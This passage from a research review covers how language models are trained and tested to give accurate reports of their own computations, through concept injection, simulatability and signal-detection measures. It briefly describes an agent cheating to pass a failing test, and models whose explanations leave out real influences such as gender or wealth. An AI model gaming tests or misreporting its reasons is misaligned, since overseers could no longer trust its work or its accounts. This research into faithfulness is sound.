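To reward accurate reports, researchers need to know the right answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained them by experiment. If q is a question about a target model M, and T(M, q) is the answer that the experiment gives, training minimises

L = −E log p(T(M, q) | q),

where p is the probability that the explaining model gives to that answer. They trained one copy of the target on these answers, trained a different model on the same answers, and compared the two.

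In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers ran it with and without the hint, then trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. In another, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change, perhaps from France to Italy. The table shows how often each model's whole prediction was right:

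| Change to Qwen3-8B | Qwen, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases, but it mattered in about half. Training largely corrected this underestimate on a question that users care about. Binder and colleagues' models had shown no advantage in predicting how hints affected them. However, anyone who can run Qwen could delete the hint and see what happens.

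The third task was to describe which inputs activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. The explaining model received the feature's direction in place of a word, much as an activation verbaliser does. Another language model scored the descriptions against published ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0.

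This suggests that a similar activation format is what helps, as Singh and colleagues had objected. The 70B model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a map from the target's activations to its own. Sharing a format still reduces the number of examples needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

### Learning to notice an injection

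Concept injection can also supply the right answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received an injected concept. They varied the layer and the strength of the injection, and tested the models on 50 new concepts. The table gives the average accuracy across all layers and strengths, where guessing would score 10%:

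| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The two larger models had already reached 100% at their best settings, so for them training mainly widened the range of settings that worked. The variety of the training also mattered. The 1B model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected at the same layer, and 14.9% when they trained it with random noise instead of concepts.

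Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it. They used 500 concepts, and in a quarter of the examples the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, so that the model couldn't rely on the text. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% of the concepts. It never reported an injection when there was none. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

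The models learned to report certain kinds of concept vector rather than tampering in general. Researchers can derive a vector for the same concept in several ways, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested vectors from methods not used in training, at the same length as the training vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of the vectors from one method, whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was 0.86, but only 1% of those from another, whose similarity was 0.29. When they injected random noise, they also counted a model's denial as correct, although noise alters the activations too.

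In Gemma, the changes caused by injecting different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction through the later layers. The untrained model transformed injected vectors similarly, but this didn't lead it to report them. Training apparently connected this existing process to the model's reports. This fits Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that a better prompt can reveal detection without training.

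Detection didn't help the models resist steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer them towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded with Gemma 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also reduced Gemma's score on a school mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the adjustment to its weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without impairing detection.

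### Accurate for the wrong reason

A trained report can be accurate because it relies on something that usually accompanies the internal signal rather than on the signal itself, which is called *causal bypass*. Rubin and colleagues report that Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed both that this can happen and that training on interventions reduces this reliance.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model reads film reviews and has to report whether an internal signal is high or low. In 95% of cases, the signal is high when the review is negative and low when it is positive. A model that only judges the review will be right 95% of the time. With natural logarithms, its average training loss can be as low as

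−(0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

Learning to read the signal itself could reduce the loss by at most another 0.20, so training gives little reward for it.

Now suppose that the researchers toss a coin for each review and set the signal to high or low accordingly:

| Review | Signal after the coin toss | Correct report | Report based on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | High | High | High |
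| Negative | Low | Low | High |
| Positive | High | High | Low |
| Positive | Low | Low | Low |

The review no longer predicts the signal, so a model that relies only on the review is right half the time, and its loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Using the signal now lowers the loss much more than it did before.

However, interventions can introduce new shortcuts. The model might detect a disturbance in its activations and reverse the answer that the review suggests. The reversed answer would be right in every row of the table. To catch this, the researchers could sometimes disturb the signal without changing the correct answer, for example by raising it when it is already high.

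*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) uses "causal bypassing" for a related problem, in which the intervention produces an accurate report without the report depending on the state it describes. For example, injecting the concept "bread" may lead a model to name it just by making the word more likely.

Morris and Plunkett argue that avoiding this problem matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a fact the model has merely learned about itself may no longer be true.

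### When training the report changes the state

Training changes the weights that produce a model's internal states, so it can alter the states that the model is learning to report. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman allowed for this by recalculating their concept vectors every 50 training steps. Otherwise, a model might have learned to recognise an old vector for "car" that no longer matched its own representation of cars. Li, Guo and colleagues kept the model being explained fixed and trained only the copy that explained it, so their trained Qwen was, strictly speaking, describing an earlier version of itself.

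Guo, Ruis and colleagues, in *Introspective Coupling*, looked at what happens when a model's behaviour changes during training but its training examples don't. The model's explanations often matched its current behaviour better than the behaviour described in the examples, which wouldn't happen if it merely copied them. The effect occurred only while the model's current behaviour remained similar enough to the behaviour described.

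*Counterfactual reflection training* deliberately uses the link between a model's reports and its behaviour. It comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which found that a model's unwritten reasoning uses the same representations (the J-space) as what it is ready to say. If so, changing what a model would say in a situation might also change how it reasons there.

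Suppose an agent is writing code and could make a failing test pass by cheating. During training, a user interrupts at this point and asks the agent to reflect. Training rewards a reply that sets out principles such as honesty, but never rewards finishing the task honestly. After training, nobody interrupts, so the agent never writes the reflection.

In Anthropic's experiments, this kind of training improved the model's behaviour in the original situations when it was not interrupted. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space in those situations, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the training worked by changing the model's internal state, and not only its answers to questions about ethics.

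This effect also complicates training accurate self-reports. If a model learns to say that it cares about honesty and then behaves more honestly, its report has become more accurate, but perhaps only because training changed the model to match the report. The model may be no better at observing itself. A researcher who wants to know what the original model was like could be misled, since training the model to describe its motives might have changed them. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest using the effect deliberately, by training a model's behaviour to match explanations of how it *should* act.

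A model's self-reports and behaviour don't always change together, though. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models at the same strength while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. Largely separate internal directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. Training a model to describe itself as cautious might therefore leave its choices unchanged. Counterfactual reflection may work better because it trains the report in the situation where the model acts, while a questionnaire asks about risk in general.

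### Does the skill carry over to new states?

Recognising a new concept vector requires much less than reporting a new kind of state. Hahami and colleagues tested whether their models could say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task they had not been trained on. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. At the best settings, it rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the skill transferred. But both tasks require finding the most disturbed sentence, and Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the skill extends to natural states, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt.

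Thompson and colleagues tested transfer more widely. They trained one version of Gemma 3 27B only to detect injections, and another both to detect them and to name the concept. Both versions detected every injection of 50 new concepts, with no false alarms. The second version named the concept 84.6% of the time, but the first did so only 2.6% of the time, so training on detection had barely helped it to identify the concept.

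Neither version became significantly better at holding a concept in mind on request. The researchers also asked whether an injected concept was a living thing, without letting the model name it. The version trained on naming answered "Popes" for the first of six concepts and "living" for the others, including concrete and spears. The untrained model answered "living" for all six. Six questions are too few to measure an ability, but the answers give no sign that the trained model could use its knowledge of the concept for anything except naming it.

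Training can also produce a report where there was none. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read where the model formed its answer. Asked about the state in various ways, the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, a model could name the state without error. The training may have given it access to the state, or only taught it to attach a label to a pattern, as a linear probe does.

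Training models to explain their behaviour seems to transfer better than training them to detect injections. Plunkett and colleagues found that examples of accurate reports improved their models' descriptions of other preferences, though they don't claim that the models were introspecting. An online post about training models to explain their behaviour "in the wild" describes a broader test. Models were trained to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and to propose causes of that behaviour and edits that would test them. The skill carried over to unfamiliar sets of questions about whether a suggested answer or a user's opinion had influenced the model. According to the post, earlier transfer was usually narrow, such as from one hint format to another.

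More varied training data might help further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues make many versions of a model, each with a different implanted behaviour, such as playing down medical problems. Since the researchers choose the behaviours, they know the correct self-report for each version. They then train a single adapter, a small addition to the weights, that should make any of these versions describe its own behaviour. An adapter that also worked on behaviours nobody had implanted would be much more useful than a detector for concept vectors.

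## How should an introspective explanation be tested?

Researchers can train a model to give accurate self-reports only if they can tell which reports are accurate. People's impressions are a poor guide, since HEX-RL's explanations won good ratings from people who couldn't know what its network had done. Stricter tests exist, and they support different conclusions:

| Test | What researchers check | What success establishes |
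|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Whether people find the explanation convincing | The explanation is plausible |
| Counterfactual simulatability | Whether a reader of the explanation can predict the system's behaviour on changed inputs | The explanation contains information about the behaviour |
| Removal or editing | Whether the behaviour changes when the named cause does | The named cause influenced the behaviour |
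| Input-only observer | Whether the report beats the guess of someone who sees only the input | The report uses information that this observer couldn't get from the input |
| Injection with controls | Whether the report changes when researchers change an internal state, and not otherwise | The report depends on that state |

### Predicting answers to changed questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes asking GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation was sensible, but it misled readers about how the model would behave.

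*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets a reader predict a system's behaviour on changed inputs. To measure it, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. People or GPT-4 then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, they made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

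An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found it (0.012). Noisy ratings can't fully explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Training a model to please human raters may therefore do nothing to make its explanations more precise.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might predict many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had other language models predict each answer with and without the explanation. If A₁ is their accuracy with it and A₀ their accuracy without it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

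NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would achieve 30% of the possible improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same before-and-after design to both human readers and language models.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They usually changed the question by substituting another real record that differed in one or two features, such as age. The models' explanations provided 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in predicting their answers to the changed questions.

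Explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer were nearly as useful as a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In the other four families, the difference was 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit therefore didn't require privileged self-knowledge, though Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of it. They excluded explanations by other models from the same family, and those might have been just as useful as the model's own.

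An average gain can hide serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

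The results also depend on how researchers change the question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. The score improved by 35 points when the change removed a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes. Success with planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model explains its ordinary answers well.

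### Changing the named cause

A rule can predict behaviour correctly even if it didn't produce that behaviour. Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing the cause it gives and checking whether the behaviour changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models propose the change themselves. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a software job. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would change its answer, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then gave it the edited résumé in a new conversation, so that it couldn't follow the earlier request, and it accepted the candidate.

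They also had models list the words that mattered most, or black them out, and checked whether the models could still answer without those words. No method worked in every case. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful kind of explanation for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and blacking out words for the larger Falcon model.

Madsen and colleagues point out that a failure may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompt. A model could also pass without knowing anything about itself if it imitates people well both when it answers and when it edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models' edits change their own answers more often, with a correlation of 0.87. The larger models' edits also overlap more with the reasons people give. These models may know themselves better, or their answers may depend more on the things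 people consider relevant.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

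To measure such gaps, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* is how much the model's answers change when another language model edits the concept:

CE = average over c′ of KL(P(answer | concept changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original question)).

The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across concepts. The table gives the results for a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, which asked who was generally incompetent:

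| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell, and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both often picked the man who was asking for help. Wealth had therefore contributed to the refusal, probably because of safety training, and the explanations left this out. GPT-3.5 got a seemingly good score of 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned the second most important influence, so a single score isn't enough to judge explanations by.

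Average scores on questions about social bias were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical questions, the averages were lower, at 0.30 to 0.50. Each average covers only 30 questions and is very uncertain (the range for GPT-3.5's 0.75 is 0.42 to 1.00), so the ranking of the models may not be reliable.

### Changing an internal state

The tests so far change the input. To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers have to change that state, as in the injection experiments. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked each model whether anything in its computation had changed. Three controls rule out simpler explanations for a correct "yes":

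- **Sham runs** are control trials on the same questions, without any internal change.
- **Random disturbances** show whether a model detects the particular change or any damage at all. Ferrara tried to match their effect on the output, because two changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.
- **A text-only observer**, an unaltered copy of the model, receives only the visible text, which shows how much a reader could infer from it.

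The measures come from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate how well people detect something from how readily they say "yes". The hit rate H is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate F is the same share for sham runs. *Sensitivity*, or d-prime, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). A model that can't tell the runs apart has a d′ of 0, however often it says "yes". *Response bias* is

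c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

which is negative for a model that tends to say "yes" and positive for one that tends to say "no".

Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in either kind of run. Over 11,216 pairs of runs with these two models, d′ was 0.004. AUROC, the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run (counting ties as half), was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. A statistical test for whether an effect is small enough to ignore put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

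A result like this means little if there was nothing to detect or the test couldn't register detection. Ferrara checked both possibilities. Linear probes could tell altered activations from unaltered ones 95.8% of the time in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. A version of Qwen trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Its d′ was 5.15 rather than infinite because the calculation treats a perfect score as 99.5%.

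Qwen's stated confidence carried some information about whether something had changed. It averaged 0.86 when nothing had changed and 0.62 when something had, although Qwen answered "no" in both cases.

Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the model but doesn't appear in what it says. This conclusion applies only to the changes and prompts tested. Other open models did detect disturbances when Fornasiere and colleagues altered every layer across a whole sentence, whereas Ferrara's main tests altered a single layer. Better prompts might also have helped, as they did for Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Ferrara could closely match the damage for only one model, and used only the weakest of three planned observers.

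### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two versions of a flight-booking agent make identical choices but explain them differently. To test the explanation "I chose this flight because it is non-stop", researchers collect 400 decisions in which the agent chose a non-stop flight. The fact F here is that the flight is non-stop.

The researchers turn off the agent's randomness, remove F from each description and run the agent again. Its choice changes in 40 decisions and stays the same in 360. A hit is now a decision where F mattered and the agent named it, and a false alarm is one where F didn't matter but the agent named it. They also have a separate model read the traveller's request and the flight details, and guess whether F mattered.

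| Measure | Version A | Version B | Input-only observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | – |
| Hit rate | 36/40 = 0.90 | 32/40 = 0.80 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 324/360 = 0.90 | 36/360 = 0.10 | 108/360 = 0.30 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 2.12 | 1.05 |
| Response bias, c | −1.28 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Choice changes when researchers remove F, in decisions where the agent named it | 36/360 = 10% | 32/68 = 47% | – |
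| Choice changes when they remove a random fact from the same decisions | 32/360 = 9% | 6/68 = 9% | – |
| Margin in d′ over the observer | −1.05 | +1.07 | – |

For Version B, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

Version A gets the better ratings, because most travellers accept "it is non-stop" as a good reason, but it fails every other test. It names F equally often whether or not F mattered, and the strongly negative c shows that it names F out of habit. Removing the fact it names has hardly more effect than removing a random one, and a stranger who reads only the request identifies the cause better than Version A does.

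Counterfactual simulatability gives the same verdict. A reader who takes Version A at its word, and so expects the choice to change only when the agent named F, is right in 36 + 36 = 72 of the 400 decisions. With Version B, the reader is right in 32 + 324 = 356, or 89%. But someone who always predicted "no change" would be right in 90%, because F so rarely mattered. Hase and Potts avoid this problem for planted cues by using the *G-mean*,

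G = √(H(1 − F)).

It is 0.30 for Version A, 0.85 for Version B, 0.70 for the observer and zero for someone who always predicts "no change".

Even Version B isn't very reliable for a user. It names F in 68 decisions and is wrong in 36 of them, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors over many decisions. Its margin also doesn't prove that it introspects, since an observer who had studied its past choices might do as well.

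### When nobody knows the right answer

In the example, the researchers could find out whether F mattered by running the agent again. They may not be able to check a report like "price counts for 40% of my decision" this way, but they can still change the conditions in a way that has a known effect and see whether the report shifts in the matching direction.

For example, researchers could train the agent on choices that favour cheap flights, without describing those choices in words. After checking that it now picks cheaper flights, they would ask how much price matters to it. The reported weight should rise. Training in the opposite direction should lower it, and weaker training should move it less. Simply telling the agent that the traveller is short of money would be a poor test, because any reader could infer that price matters more. The researchers should also try changing how the agent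 talks about price without changing its choices. A faithful report of the weight should not change.

Karvonen and colleagues test explanations in ordinary conversations without knowing the cause of the behaviour beforehand. They edit the prompt, collect 30 responses to each version, and measure the change in how often the behaviour occurs. A claim that the edit matters counts as true if the change is at least 50 percentage points and false if it is 15 points or less. They discard cases in between. In one conversation, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts they tested, but never with R or JavaScript. This is good evidence that the choice of MATLAB mattered, even though nobody knows what happened inside the model.

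Ferrara recommends testing internal changes at a range of strengths. If a model reports a change too weak to measurably affect its output, it can't be inferring the change from its own damaged text. Ferrara couldn't complete this analysis because the models detected too little for it to be meaningful.

### When the test disturbs the system

Most of these tests put the system in a state it would rarely or never reach on its own. Ferrara accepts that detecting an imposed change is only indirect evidence about ordinary computation.

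Edited text can be unnatural too. Madsen and colleagues replaced important words with "[REDACTED]" and worried that this might confuse the models. They were reassured that results were similar when the models did the redacting themselves, but the models still had to classify text full of the same markers.

When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. Using unedited records avoids this, but two patients may differ in two features at once, so a correct prediction doesn't show which feature mattered. Removing one fact at a time avoids that problem, but the same information may remain elsewhere in the input, as with HEX-RL's graph.

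Randomness in a model's answers limits how well any explanation can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve an NSG of only 77.8%, because the model doesn't always give that answer. Its explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Disturbing a model can also make its answers unreadable, and researchers have to decide how to count them. In Ferrara's experiments, altered runs produced more unreadable answers than sham runs. Leaving out the unreadable answers gave a d′ of 0.004, while counting them as no detection gave −0.12. Neither figure is evidence that the models could detect the changes, but a difference of that size could create or hide a small positive result in another study.
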